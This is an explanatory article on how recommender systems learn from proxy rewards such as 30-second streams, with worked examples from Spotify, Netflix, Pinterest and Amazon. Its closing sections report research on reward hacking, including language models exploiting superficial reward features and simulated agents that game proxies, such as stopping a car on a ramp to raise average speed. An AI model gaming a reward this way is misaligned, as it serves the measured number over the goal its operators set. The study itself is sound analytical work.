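# Intermediate rewards for recommender systems: the 30-second stream and other stand-ins for long-run engagement

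## What does a recommender learn from, and why not from long-run engagement itself?

A recommender system is software that chooses which items from a large catalogue to show each user, such as songs, films, podcasts, news articles or products. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) estimated that Netflix's recommender influenced the choice of about 80% of the hours members streamed. When Netflix still sent DVDs by post, its recommender predicted how many stars a member would give a film. Streaming let Netflix record what each member played, on which device and at what hour, and which recommendations went unplayed. Its algorithms came to rely on those records rather than on star ratings.

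To learn from behaviour, a recommender needs a number that rates the outcome of each recommendation. That number should arrive within seconds or days, because the system has to keep making recommendations in the meantime. But the platform cares about whether people still use the service, or still pay for it, months later. Most systems therefore learn from a proxy reward, or intermediate reward, which is an early signal that stands in for this long-run goal.

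### One turn of the cycle

A recommender agent is a system that chooses items and adjusts its choices according to the results. When a user opens a music app on her phone on a Monday morning, the agent picks a playlist from a set of candidates based on the context: her past listening, her device, the hour and the day. The playlist's cover then appears on her screen, which counts as an impression. She either taps the cover and listens or scrolls past. The platform converts her response into a number, the reward, for instance 1 if she plays at least 30 seconds and 0 otherwise. The agent records the context, choice and reward, and uses its records to update its policy, which is the rule by which it picks an item for a given user and situation. Choices that earned high rewards become more frequent in similar situations.

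*Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle of this kind that Spotify launched on its Home page in March 2025. The agent chooses a mix of music and podcasts rather than individual songs, and a further step fills the page with shelves (rows of recommendations) to match. The reward is 1 if the user engages with any shelf on the page, say by streaming from it, and 0 if not. The team updates the model in batches rather than after every visit. They collected three weeks of records, trained the model on the first two weeks and kept the third for evaluation.

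The agent observes a reward only for what it showed, so there is no data on how the Monday-morning user would have responded to the playlist that came second. An agent that always repeats its top-ranked option will never correct a mistaken estimate of the runner-up, so it has to experiment a little. Spotify's agent does so in 1.5% of cases by drawing the mix at random. These draws worked better when they stayed near the user's usual habits than when every mix was equally likely.

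### What the system maximises

Spotify's Home agent is a contextual bandit, a learning method that picks an item for the present situation and counts only the reward of that one choice. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, applied the idea to news at Yahoo, with a click as the reward, and got 12.5% more clicks than from a standard bandit that ignored the context. In symbols, the method looks for the policy π that solves

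$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,a)\,\big]$$

where x is the context, a the item that the policy picks, r the reward, and E the average over users, situations and any randomness in the choice.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the method for choosing actions that maximise the sum of rewards over a sequence of steps. A step may be a day, a visit or one item in a feed. The objective becomes

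$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\Big]$$

where r_t is the reward at step t. Today's choice can now matter through its effect on tomorrow's user, who may have acquired a new favourite show or lost patience with the app. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now. At γ = 0 only the first reward survives and the problem is a bandit again.

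*Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2024) models Spotify listeners with a discount factor, γ, equal to the chance that a user who is active today has not left by tomorrow. A reward thirty days away then counts in proportion to the chance that the user is still around. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), so γ = 59/60 gives a horizon of about 60 days. Recommenders described as reinforcement learning can have much shorter horizons. Maystre and colleagues point to earlier ones that make one recommendation per step and use discount factors of 0.4 and 0.9, which by the same formula give horizons of fewer than two steps and of ten steps.

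Neither objective determines what r should be. An engineer can reward an RL system for clicks, or a bandit for "minutes listened over the next 60 days". For example, in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Song and colleagues (2019) define the reward at each step of a shopping feed as a weighted sum of clicks, further scrolling and how soon the user comes back, and leave the weights to the designer.

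In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) define an ideal long-run objective for Pinterest. The reward is 1 if the user returns or stays active within a set window after the recommendation and 0 otherwise, and the objective is the discounted sum of those rewards. They then optimise a proxy instead of this objective.

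### Delay and noise

A 60-day outcome takes 60 days to observe, so a podcast released this morning doesn't have one. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), who worked on this problem at Spotify, make this point about recently released content in *Impatient Bandits*. A system that uses clicks as the reward can drop a poor choice the same day, but one that relies on complete 60-day outcomes must make an enormous number of further choices over two months before it learns anything about the new show. Offering the show to ten times as many people on its first day does not help, because none of their outcomes will be complete on day 59. Delay is much less of a problem for older items, which already have outcomes from past listeners. Delay alone would therefore justify proxies for new releases, but hardly for a whole catalogue.

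Noise affects old and new items alike. Here is the arithmetic with invented numbers. Suppose that minutes listened over 60 days have a standard deviation of 1,000 across users, and that one recommendation adds 1 minute on average compared with the alternative. To detect the difference, a platform can run an A/B test, an experiment that assigns users at random to two or more versions of a system and compares the outcomes. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) gives a widely used rule of thumb for the number of users in each group, with σ for the standard deviation and δ for the effect:

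$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{16 \times 1{,}000^2}{1^2} = 16{,}000{,}000$$

The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 15.7, rounded up. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) explains that the factor of 2 is there because both groups contribute their own variance. The other factor, (1.96 + 0.84)², reflects the usual tolerances of a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real effect. Because the effect is squared, detecting a difference of half a minute instead of one minute would raise the requirement fourfold, to 64 million per group. Even then, the experiment would settle only one comparison between two recommendations, while a recommender has to rank thousands of items for many kinds of user.

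The same difficulty appears in real data. Maystre and colleagues reused a Spotify test in which each user received one podcast recommendation from one of two policies, which their experiments had shown to differ markedly in long-term performance. Even with a sample of 2,560,000 users, they could not statistically distinguish the two policies by total podcast minutes across the whole app over 60 days. They compare the task to measuring the effect of one unhealthy meal on lifetime health.

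Retention, meaning whether or how often a user comes back over a later period, is no easier to measure. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt calculated in 2015 that if half the members in a test stay subscribed, Netflix needs roughly 2 million members per group to measure a difference of 0.1 percentage points. That is about what you get if an observed difference of that size only has to be statistically significant. The rule of thumb gives 4 million because it also requires an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

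*The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) ranked 70 metrics from one company's archive of experiments by reliability, the share of the variation in measured effects that comes from true differences between experiments rather than chance. The company's goal metric, profit during the experiment and the four weeks after it, came last at 0.104, while the median candidate for a stand-in reached 0.759. This shows that a company's most important metric can be its least reliable, but the 0.104 figure does not carry over to retention, and the paper explicitly makes no claim about other platforms.

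### Credit and coordination

Even after a good long-run outcome has been observed, it is hard to tell which recommendation led to it. Maystre and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical listener who searches for "podcast" on the first day and finds, among the personalised results, a show they call Podcast X, which releases new episodes regularly. Over the following weeks, other parts of the app remind her of the show. She also does many unrelated things in that time, some of them with personalised playlists. Sixty days later she is still listening to Podcast X.

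The search result that introduced the show is an obvious candidate for the credit, but she might have forgotten the show without the reminders. A playlist she enjoyed before the discovery may be the reason she was still using the app. The first recommendation may also be worth a lot only if later ones resurface the show. Giving every impression in the 60 days an equal share of the credit would reward hundreds of items she scrolled past.

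Other platforms have the same problem. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023) compares it to the game of Go, where the result comes at the end and it is hard to tell what each move contributed. At Pinterest, *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) notes that a sequence of several days may contain thousands of recommended items. If a user saves a recipe and later returns to it, the paper's framework credits the recipe for the return and gives no credit to the other items she viewed. This rule makes assigning credit manageable, but it doesn't establish whether she would have come back anyway.

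In principle, randomisation answers that question. If the app shows Podcast X to a randomly chosen group of users and not to otherwise similar users, the difference in their later listening measures the average effect of the recommendation. But this is the comparison that needed 16 million users per group in the invented example, so the credit problem leads back to the noise problem. RL theory also defines credit coherently, as the expected total of future rewards if the agent shows this item now and the existing system makes every other choice. I think most statisticians would agree that this is a good definition, but it makes the value of each recommendation depend on what the rest of the app does.

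That dependence creates an organisational problem as well as a mathematical one. At Spotify, separate teams run the home page, search and the playlists, and each optimises for an immediate outcome in its own part of the app, such as whether a user streams something after a search. Several of these teams helped make Podcast X a habit. If the search team trains its system to introduce shows that users grow to like over time, the benefit depends on whether the home page later brings those shows back, which the search team does not control. Similarly, Wang and colleagues observe that Pinterest's home feed, search and notifications have different product goals, so a reward that one team designs may not transfer cleanly to another. Teams can use immediate, local rewards without negotiating with each other, which probably explains some of these rewards' popularity.

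### Reward, test metric and goal

A platform works with three quantities. The reward is the number the system learns to maximize with each recommendation. The test metric is the number people use after an A/B test to decide whether a new version replaces the old one. The long-run goal is what the platform's operators want over months, such as continued use or subscription.

The test metric can be closer to the goal than the reward is, because a test changes many recommendations for each user. In the invented example, if a new policy improves 100 recommendations per user and each adds 1 minute, the effect is 100 minutes, and the rule of thumb drops from 16 million users per group to 1,600. This assumes the gains add up, which is optimistic because an hour with one podcast often displaces an hour with another. Even so, the combined effect can be large enough to measure when the effect of a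 single recommendation is not.

| System | Reward | Metrics in the A/B test | Long-run goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify's Home mix (Feijer and colleagues) | 1 if the user engages with any shelf | Streams per impression, share of users who start a stream from Home, total minutes streamed | Long-term satisfaction, which the team names as future work |
| Spotify's podcast recommendations (Maystre and colleagues) | Days on which the user listens to the recommended show | First listens, active days and minutes with the show; in a larger test, podcast minutes across the app | Long-term satisfaction |
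| Pinterest's feeds (Wang and colleagues) | Signals from the user's near-term activity, such as later saves and downloads | Engagement and retention-related metrics | Retention |

The terms in this field are easy to confuse. Companies often call the goal metric their "north star". *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) reports that teams use it to set priorities and decide on launches, but that it often changes too little in an experiment to give a clear result. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) adds that north stars are often slow to react. Both papers therefore look for a "proxy metric" to replace the north star in judging A/B tests, not to serve as a reward for training a recommender. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) describes a method, used at Netflix, that combines the two to judge a test, partly because they can give conflicting results.

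A stand-in can improve without any gain in long-run engagement. In the Home test, Feijer and colleagues raised streams per impression by 3.93% overall and total minutes by 1.28%, but neither figure measures whether more people stayed with Spotify. Netflix had years of such results by 2015. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt reported several clear wins a year, in which members used the changed feature more, watched more overall and cancelled less. More often, overall viewing rose by too little to affect retention. Even more often, members used the changed feature more but total viewing and retention did not change, sometimes because the feature had taken viewing from other parts of the product.

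## Why count a song as a success after 30 seconds, and what does the cut-off throw away?

A click records a user's interest before she has tried the item. On a news page it depends heavily on the headline, and on a phone it may be accidental. The Yahoo news recommender that Li and colleagues trained on clicks in 2010 gave an article the same credit whether the reader finished it or closed it at once.

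Several companies then moved from measuring clicks to measuring time spent. In 2012 YouTube changed its ranking to favour videos that people kept watching over those they only clicked on. In *Beyond Clicks* (2014), Xing Yi and colleagues at Yahoo proposed dwell time, the time a reader spends on an article after clicking, as a better sign of interest than clicks. They adjusted it for device and type of content because typical reading times vary with both.

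Spotify's 30-second stream reduces listening time to a yes or no, much like a click. Dragone, Mehrotra and Lalmas (2019) tried to improve this reward in *Deriving User- and Content-specific Rewards for Contextual Bandits*. Bart ("bandits for recommendations as treatments"), a contextual bandit for Spotify's home page, learned from it. In *Explore, Exploit, and Explain*, McInerney, Lacker and colleagues (2018) describe how Bart arranged recommendations into shelves, each with an explanation of why its contents were there. For every impression, Bart logged the item, the shelf, the context and whether the user had streamed.

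The same 30-second cut-off applied to every user and every playlist, according to Kuldeep's (2021) blog post *Spotify*, which appears to retell a talk by one of the company's researchers. That is a very low bar for a playlist, since 30 seconds is less than 1% of an hour of music. A listener who tries three songs for ten seconds each and then leaves seems to pass it.

### The case for a cut-off

The reward is available 30 seconds after the user taps. Every impression produces a reward, because a playlist the user ignores scores 0. An accidental play usually ends early enough to score 0 too. Spotify also counts a play for royalties at 30 seconds, so the threshold already had a commercial meaning.

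Plentiful rewards matter because each one carries so little information. McInerney and colleagues imagine two items with the same true click rate of 10%, each shown ten times. The two will get the same number of clicks only 31.3% of the time, and otherwise one will look better by luck.

A yes-or-no reward also makes the model simple. It only has to predict the probability of a stream for each playlist, and the page can then rank playlists by that probability. Spotify's *Personalizing explainable recommendations with bandits*, a patent on Bart, starts from logistic regression:

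$$\hat r = \sigma(\theta^{\top}x), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here x describes the user, the item, the explanation and the context, θ is a list of learned weights, and σ turns the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. This version ranks the items in the same order for everyone, so the patent adds terms for how pairs of features interact, such as a user's age group and a playlist. *Carousel Personalization in Music Streaming Apps with Contextual Bandits* (2020), from the streaming service Deezer, also assumes 1/0 rewards. Each playlist then has a single unknown probability of success, and the task is to find the playlists with the highest probabilities as fast as possible.

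The method doesn't require a binary reward, though. According to Spotify's patent, the binary outcome is a convenience, and a better measure of satisfaction could replace it if σ were dropped and the model trained on squared error. Speed is a good reason to prefer 30 seconds to 60 days, but a weak one for rejecting full listening time, because a song ends within minutes and the patent's system already adds listening time to the log as slightly delayed feedback. McInerney and colleagues knew the choice was open. They list as a limitation that Bart maximises the reward they defined, and they ask whether that reward approximates user satisfaction.

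### Two songs

Suppose two songs each last 200 seconds. Every listener leaves song A at 35 seconds. For song B, 60% of listeners play the whole song and 40% skip at 10 seconds. Song B's mean listening time is 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 10 = 124 seconds.

| | Song A | Song B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward with a 30-second cut-off | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Reward with a 60-second cut-off | 0 | 0.6 |
| Mean seconds played | 35 | 124 |
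| Mean share of the song played | 17.5% | 62% |

A bandit with the 30-second reward learns to play song A, which nobody finishes, and loses almost three-quarters of the listening time that song B would have brought. It would learn to play A with any cut-off above 10 and up to 35 seconds, but B with any cut-off above 35 and up to 200 seconds.

The loss is easy to state in general. Let T be the time a listener stays with an item. The expected reward with a cut-off at c is the probability that T is at least c. Mean listening time depends on that probability at every moment:

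$$\mathbb{E}[r]=P(T\ge c), \qquad \mathbb{E}[T]=\int_0^{\infty}P(T\ge t)\,dt$$

On a curve showing the share of listeners who remain after each second, the average 30-second reward is the height at 30 seconds, while the mean listening time is the area under the curve. Skips after 2 seconds and 29 seconds both count as 0, although the earlier one probably shows a firmer dislike. Leaving at 31 seconds counts as 1, the same as playing the song to the end.

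How much this matters depends on the shapes of the curves. If the song with more listeners at 30 seconds also has more at 60, 120 and the end, the cut-off ranks the songs correctly and loses only the size of the difference. The ranking goes wrong when the curves cross after the cut-off, as they do for A and B. That example is extreme, but crossing curves are likely on a home page that mixes pop playlists with sleep sounds and podcasts, because people use them so differently.

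### What raw seconds get wrong

The obvious alternative is to use the listening time itself as the reward. *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation of Content Blending in Station-Based Music Experiences* (Weaver, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Amazon Music that works this way. When a customer asks for something like "play more like Foo Fighters", the service plays one track after another. For each of a few hundred candidate tracks, a model predicts a function of how long the customer will listen, and the service plays the track with the highest score. The paper's main reward for judging such a system is the number of seconds the customer listens to a track.

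With that reward, song B scores higher than song A. But if a listener finishes both a seven-minute track and a three-minute track, the longer one scores more than twice as high, even if she liked the shorter one better. Rewarding the share of the track she plays removes this advantage but favors short tracks, which are easier to finish.

Background play is a worse problem for a reward that counts seconds. In an invented example, 999 of every 1,000 listeners to C, a playlist of rain sounds, stop after 100 seconds, and one falls asleep and leaves it on for eight hours (28,800 seconds). The mean is about 129 seconds, so one sleeping listener puts C ahead of song B. The standard deviation is about 900 seconds, seven times the mean, so the system also needs a great many plays to estimate the mean. With a 1/0 reward, no single play can count for more than 1. Capping each play at 200 seconds would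 also fix the problem, because C's mean would fall back to about 100 seconds. Amazon's station is less exposed to this problem than a reward that counts seconds over a whole playlist, because it counts seconds per track and a track ends.

The choice of reward depends on the interface too. Bellini, Shi and colleagues (2025), also at Amazon, generally optimise the home page for engagement, and use listening time where the interface can only play a single recommendation. This makes sense because users have to pick something on a home page, so a start shows some interest; on a station the next track starts by itself, and how long the user lets it run is most of what the service can observe.

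A team that rewards listening time may still want a cut-off for some purposes. Weaver and colleagues also wanted customers to hear more new releases, and they count a new-release play as successful if the customer listens for at least 30 seconds to a track released within the last 30 days. Before each track, their method decides at random, with a set probability, whether to favor new releases. If so, the service plays the highest-scoring new release if there is one; otherwise, it plays the highest-scoring track of any age. In a 14-day live test, favoring new releases with a probability of 25% raised successful new-release plays per customer by 61.81% and lowered total listening time by 0.71%. Weaver and colleagues warn against treating this as an obvious win, since even small changes in listening time may matter to the business.

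### A separate cut-off for each group

Dragone, Mehrotra and Lalmas kept a cut-off but changed where it falls. They object to the 30-second rule because streaming time depends heavily on who is listening and to what. Kuldeep gives the examples of sleep playlists, which people stream for much longer than the average playlist, and jazz listeners, whose streaming times have a different distribution from those of users as a whole.

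It might be ideal to set a separate cut-off for every pair of user and playlist, but most pairs have no listening data to base one on. Kuldeep describes a sample of roughly 800,000 users, 900,000 playlists and 8 million interactions between them. That is about ten playlists per user, and only about one in 90,000 possible pairs has any data.

The solution was co-clustering, which groups the rows and columns of a table at the same time. Here, the table has a row for each user, a column for each playlist and the streaming time in each cell. The algorithm groups users and playlists so that streaming times are similar within each pairing of a user group and a playlist group, and different from those in other pairings. It uses only streaming times, not genre labels, but the researchers could recognise some of the resulting groups by their most frequent genres, such as French variety music.

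Each block of the table then has its own distribution of streaming times, and that distribution sets the reward. In the simplest version the cut-off is the block's mean:

$$r(u,p)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } t_{u,p}\ \ge\ \mu_{g(u),\,h(p)}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where t is how long user u streams playlist p, g(u) is the user's group, h(p) is the playlist's group and μ is the mean streaming time in their block. With invented means of four hours for sleep playlists and eight minutes for pop, a 20-minute play would be a failure on the first and a success on the second.

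Kuldeep also describes two softer versions. One gives partial credit of 0.5 or 0.75 for plays near the mean, within a band that depends on how spread out the block is. The other gives a continuous score between 0 and 1, based on where the play falls in the block's distribution. The plain mean did best, although both softer versions keep information that a hard cut-off discards. Kuldeep suggests that the finer scores added too much noise.

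A single threshold for everyone, chosen from the overall distribution of streaming times, beat the 30-second cut-off. Setting separate thresholds for groups of users worked about as well as setting them for groups of playlists, and grouping both worked best. Random thresholds within the groups did worse than thresholds based on the data. Most of the problem therefore seems to have been where the cut-off was set, with little of it due to using a cut-off at all.

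Dragone and colleagues report that rewards based on co-clusters improved the expected stream rate by over 25% compared with the standard 1/0 reward. But because the cut-off is each co-cluster's own mean, the reward doesn't reflect differences in listening time between co-clusters. Suppose that in one co-cluster 60% of plays last 5 seconds and 40% last 30 seconds. The mean is 15 seconds and the average reward is 0.4. In another, 60% of plays last 5 minutes and 40% last an hour. The mean is 27 minutes and the average reward is again 0.4. A bandit choosing between the two would get the same average reward from either, although people listen to the second kind of playlist 108 times as long on average. Some of that difference comes from different uses of music, and the method is supposed to remove that part. Some of it may come from the first playlists being bad, which the reward no longer shows.

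### Where the 25% comes from

Kuldeep describes an offline evaluation on records that an earlier system had collected, and mentions no A/B test of the new rewards. The "expected stream rate" is therefore a calculation of what the stream rate would have been if a different policy had chosen the recommendations.

The general method is off-policy evaluation, and it works because the old policy made some of its choices at random. Say it showed playlist P in 10% of visits and playlist Q in 90%, and the candidate policy would always show P. You can then estimate the candidate's results from the visits in which P happened to appear, counting each of them ten times and the others not at all. Weaver and colleagues give the standard formula, called inverse propensity scoring:

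$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,r_i, \qquad w_i=\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{0}(a_i\mid x_i)}$$

Here r is the logged reward, and the weight w is the probability that the new policy π would have made the logged choice, divided by the probability that the old policy π₀ made it. If the old policy rarely made a choice that the new one would make often, a few visits get very large weights and the estimate becomes unreliable. Weaver and colleagues divide the estimate by the average weight, which makes it steadier.

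The speaker in Kuldeep's account claims that offline estimates, when done properly, correlate highly with A/B results, and that they mainly help a team choose which tests to run. In the Amazon work, the offline estimates for the 25% coin were a 732% rise in successful new-release plays and a 1.63% fall in seconds per track. The live test showed changes in the same directions, a 61.81% rise and a 0.71% fall. Weaver and colleagues expected some gap because the offline numbers are averages per track and the live ones are totals per customer.

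Their second experiment was less reassuring. They chose the coin's bias for four new models to keep new-release plays close to the production system's level, but in the live test those plays differed from that level by between −6.48% and +0.95%. The offline estimate had put one model slightly behind on listening time (−0.15%), but it came out slightly ahead in the live test (+0.28%).

None of this carries over directly to Spotify's data, but it suggests that "over 25%" is decent evidence that group-specific rewards beat the 30-second rule, and weak evidence of how much they beat it by. The estimate is also about streams, not long-run use.

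### A one-second cut-off at Pinterest

Pinterest has run live tests of cut-offs that count very short views as failures. When a user taps on a Pin (an image or video that people can save), a closer view opens, which Pinterest calls a closeup. Wang and colleagues found that closeups of less than a second seldom lead to a save or a long click, and that users often end the session right after them. These views are about as common as saves, so they provide plenty of data. The team decided to treat them as a negative reward.

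A view counts as shallow if it is shorter than the cut-off and the user takes no valuable action afterwards, such as a save. The second condition allows for users who decide quickly. A 0.8-second view of a recipe is not shallow if the user then saves it. The home-feed model predicts how likely a Pin is to get a shallow view, and the ranking score goes down as that probability goes up.

Before launch, the team compared cut-offs of 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds on past data. Very short cut-offs caught too few views to make a difference, while long ones included views that were not rejections and made the signal worse at predicting return visits. The team launched with a 1-second cut-off for everyone.

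The home feed's overall metrics improved, but a longer measurement showed retention and engagement trending down among "non-core" (less active) users. The penalty also moved people from the home feed into Related Pins, the recommendations shown with an opened Pin, while engagement elsewhere in the app fell. Wang and colleagues give no figures for the harm.

The two groups looked at Pins at different speeds. The chance that a closeup leads to a further action rises sharply at around 1 second for core users and about 0.5 seconds for non-core users. Under the uniform rule, a non-core user who looked at a Pin for 0.7 seconds and moved on counted as having rejected it, even though views of that length often showed some interest. The ranking was probably learning to hide Pins that these users might have liked. Very active users supply more of the activity in any overall metric, which may be why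 the first results looked fine.

For the second launch, the team set the cut-off at 1 second for core users and 0.5 seconds for everyone else, and ran the experiment for a month. Successful sessions rose by 0.16% in both groups, and unsuccessful sessions fell by 0.40% overall. Total time in the app rose by 0.35% (0.46% for core users and 0.24% for the others), with gains of 0.2% on the home feed and 0.5% on Related Pins. Users also hid and reported fewer Pins. Counts of daily and weekly active users now trended upward in both groups.

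The team also re-tuned the strength of the penalty when it introduced the new cut-offs, so some of the improvement may come from the re-tuning and not from treating the groups differently. Pinterest counts a session as successful if it contains at least one action from a list that includes searches, saves and closeups, so a session with only a very short closeup would seem to qualify. The trends in active users are better evidence that the harm went away, although the paper doesn't report their size in this experiment.

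The right cut-off also depends on the part of the app. People look at Pins for longer in Related Pins than on the home feed, and the analysis for Related Pins pointed to a 2-second cut-off without the condition about later actions. In a separate month-long test, that penalty raised successful sessions by 0.14% and sessions longer than five minutes by 0.70%.

Dragone and colleagues set each group's cut-off at its average listening time, so a group with short listening times gets an easier standard. At Pinterest, Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by looking for the point where a longer view starts to predict that the user will do something more, and they checked the candidate cut-offs against return visits. Their method needs more data than an average does, because it requires tracking what users do next, and it still missed the non-core users until the team measured them separately.

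## How does maximising an imperfect reward lead to worse recommendations?

A recommender that searches the catalogue for the highest rewards also finds songs whose rewards overstate their value to listeners. This can happen even though, in the platform's logs, the songs with higher rewards may well be the ones that listeners value more. Sometimes the overrated songs only make the improvement in recommendations smaller. In other cases they make the new recommendations worse than the old ones, and searching harder makes them worse still.

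### Dilution

Suppose a song's value to a listener is drawn at random from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward is that value plus an error, drawn separately from the same distribution. The recommender picks the song with the highest reward out of 1,000.

The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws is about 3.24 on average. The reward is the sum of value and error, which gives it a variance of 2, so the highest reward is about 3.24 × √2, or 4.6. Value and error contribute equally to that variance, so on average half of a high reward is value, and the chosen song is worth about 2.3. That is far better than a random song, which is worth 0 on average, but a recommender that could observe value directly would find a song worth about 3.24.

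If the error has a standard deviation of σ instead of 1, a song with reward p has an expected value of

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{value}\mid \text{reward}=p]=\frac{p}{1+\sigma^{2}}$$

and the best of 1,000 songs by reward is worth about 3.24/√(1 + σ²). At σ = 3 the winning reward is about 10.2 and the song is worth about 1.0. More search still helps, though. With σ = 1, the top song out of a million is worth about 3.4 instead of 2.3.

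The formula also suggests a partial remedy, marking down uncertain rewards before ranking. A familiar song with a reward of 3 and an error of 0.5 has an expected value of 2.4. A new release with a reward of 4 and an error of 2 has an expected value of 0.8, so the familiar song should rank first. If every song has the same error, marking down corrects the forecast but doesn't change the ranking.

If the error is independent of value, the chosen song cannot be worse on average than a random one, because extra value never lowers a song's chance of being chosen. This holds even when the errors are very uneven. Suppose a logging fault adds 100 to the reward of one song in a hundred. About ten songs out of 1,000 then have inflated rewards, and the recommender picks the best of those ten, which is worth about 1.5. But replacing a human editor with the recommender can still be a mistake. In the first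 example, an editor whose picks average 2.5 would do better than the recommender.

### Reversal

The second failure needs an error that is related to value. Call it bait: a misleading title or cover, say, that gets people to press play on something they then regret. Suppose

$$\text{reward}=\text{quality}+\text{bait},\qquad \text{value}=\text{quality}-\text{bait}$$

| | Quality | Bait | Reward | Value |
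|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song X | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Song Y | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The recommender chooses song Y, which leaves the listener worse off than silence would. More data would not help, because the recommender has measured both rewards correctly.

How bad this gets depends on how much bait varies across the songs the recommender can choose from. Let quality and bait be independent, with averages of 0, and let quality have a standard deviation of 1. Picking the highest reward out of 1,000 songs then gives these results:

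| Standard deviation of bait | Correlation of reward and value | Reward of the chosen song | Value of the chosen song |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 4.6 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.60 | 7.2 | −4.3 |

Choosing songs by this reward works very well in the first row but does harm in the last. A larger catalogue makes the harm worse, and with a million songs, the one with the highest reward is worth about −6.5.

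*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the rewards that train language models in a similar way:

$$r=\alpha q+(1-\alpha)s$$

The variable q is the true chance that a person would accept an answer, and s is a feature that was rewarded in the training data but does not make answers acceptable in use. If s is unrelated to q, maximising r raises q by less. If s tends to be high where q is low, maximising r can lower q. The paper gives a small example in which training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward had looked predictive.

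### Why a good correlation in the logs is not enough

A careful team would check the correlation between reward and value before relying on the reward, but it can only do so on songs that the old policy played. Suppose editors chose those songs and avoided bait, so bait has a standard deviation of 0.2 in the logs, compared with 2 in the full catalogue. The team finds a correlation of 0.92 in the logs and trains a recommender on the reward. The recommender then searches the full catalogue, where the correlation is −0.60 (last row of the table).

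Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the same process in language models. Early in training, a high reward correlates with real quality. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the data used to build the reward. The scores for these outputs can depend mostly on superficial features. They connect this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

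Random recommendations can reveal the problem only if they include the baited songs. An agent that experiments close to a user's habits, as Spotify's Home agent does with its mix of music and podcasts, annoys fewer people but learns less about recommendations far from those habits.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on a proxy reward in simulations where they knew the true reward. They measured the correlation between the two rewards across 30 runs of the same agent, once early in training and once when the proxy was at its highest. In most cases the correlation was clearly positive both times, although somewhat lower the second time, and training still lowered the true reward.

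This is possible because the correlation is measured across runs of one policy, while the damage comes from switching policies. On a music service, sessions with more streams could be more satisfying under both the old policy and the new one, even if the average session under the new policy has more streams and is less satisfying. Correlation was still informative, since pairs of rewards with very high correlations showed no such failure and pairs with negative correlations showed the worst failures.

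### Reward hacking and its kinds

Reward hacking occurs when the measured reward rises in ways that fail or harm the goal it stands for. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses a narrower definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, hacking occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward under a reference policy, such as the system now in use, but optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy. Replacing an existing recommendation of song X with song Y is therefore hacking, but dilution is not if the new recommendations still improve on the old ones.

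Neither definition requires intent. A bandit that promotes song Y has no notion of the listener's regret, since it receives only the rewards.

Pan and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a proxy can differ from the true reward. The music examples here are invented.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | The proxy has the right ingredients in the wrong proportions | A service cares about streams today and songs saved for later, but gives saves too little weight, so it plays familiar hits and few discoveries |
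| Wrong concept | The proxy measures a different thing that is supposed to capture the same idea | A service takes average session length as a measure of enjoyment |
| Wrong scope | The proxy covers only part of the relevant time, place or population | The home page earns a reward for its own streams, including those it takes from search |

Average session length can rise even as people listen less. Ten sessions of 60 minutes and ten of 5 minutes average 32.5 minutes. If the app becomes so awkward for quick visits that the ten short sessions disappear, the average rises to 60 minutes, but total listening falls from 650 minutes to 600.

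Pan and colleagues found a similar problem in one of their traffic simulations. The true goal was to keep commutes short, and the proxy was the average speed of all cars. Agents with small neural networks learned to merge a car onto a highway, which slowed other traffic slightly, but agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. The many cars on the highway then moved faster, which raised the average speed, but the cars stuck on the ramp made the average commute much longer. The behaviour changed suddenly at a certain network size, so results from smaller networks were little help in predicting it.

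The experiments covered nine proxies in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment and an Atari game. More capable agents earned a lower true reward for five of them: one of the four with wrong weights, three of the four with a wrong concept, and the only one with a wrong scope. Wrong weights may be the mildest problem, but nine cases are too few to settle it.

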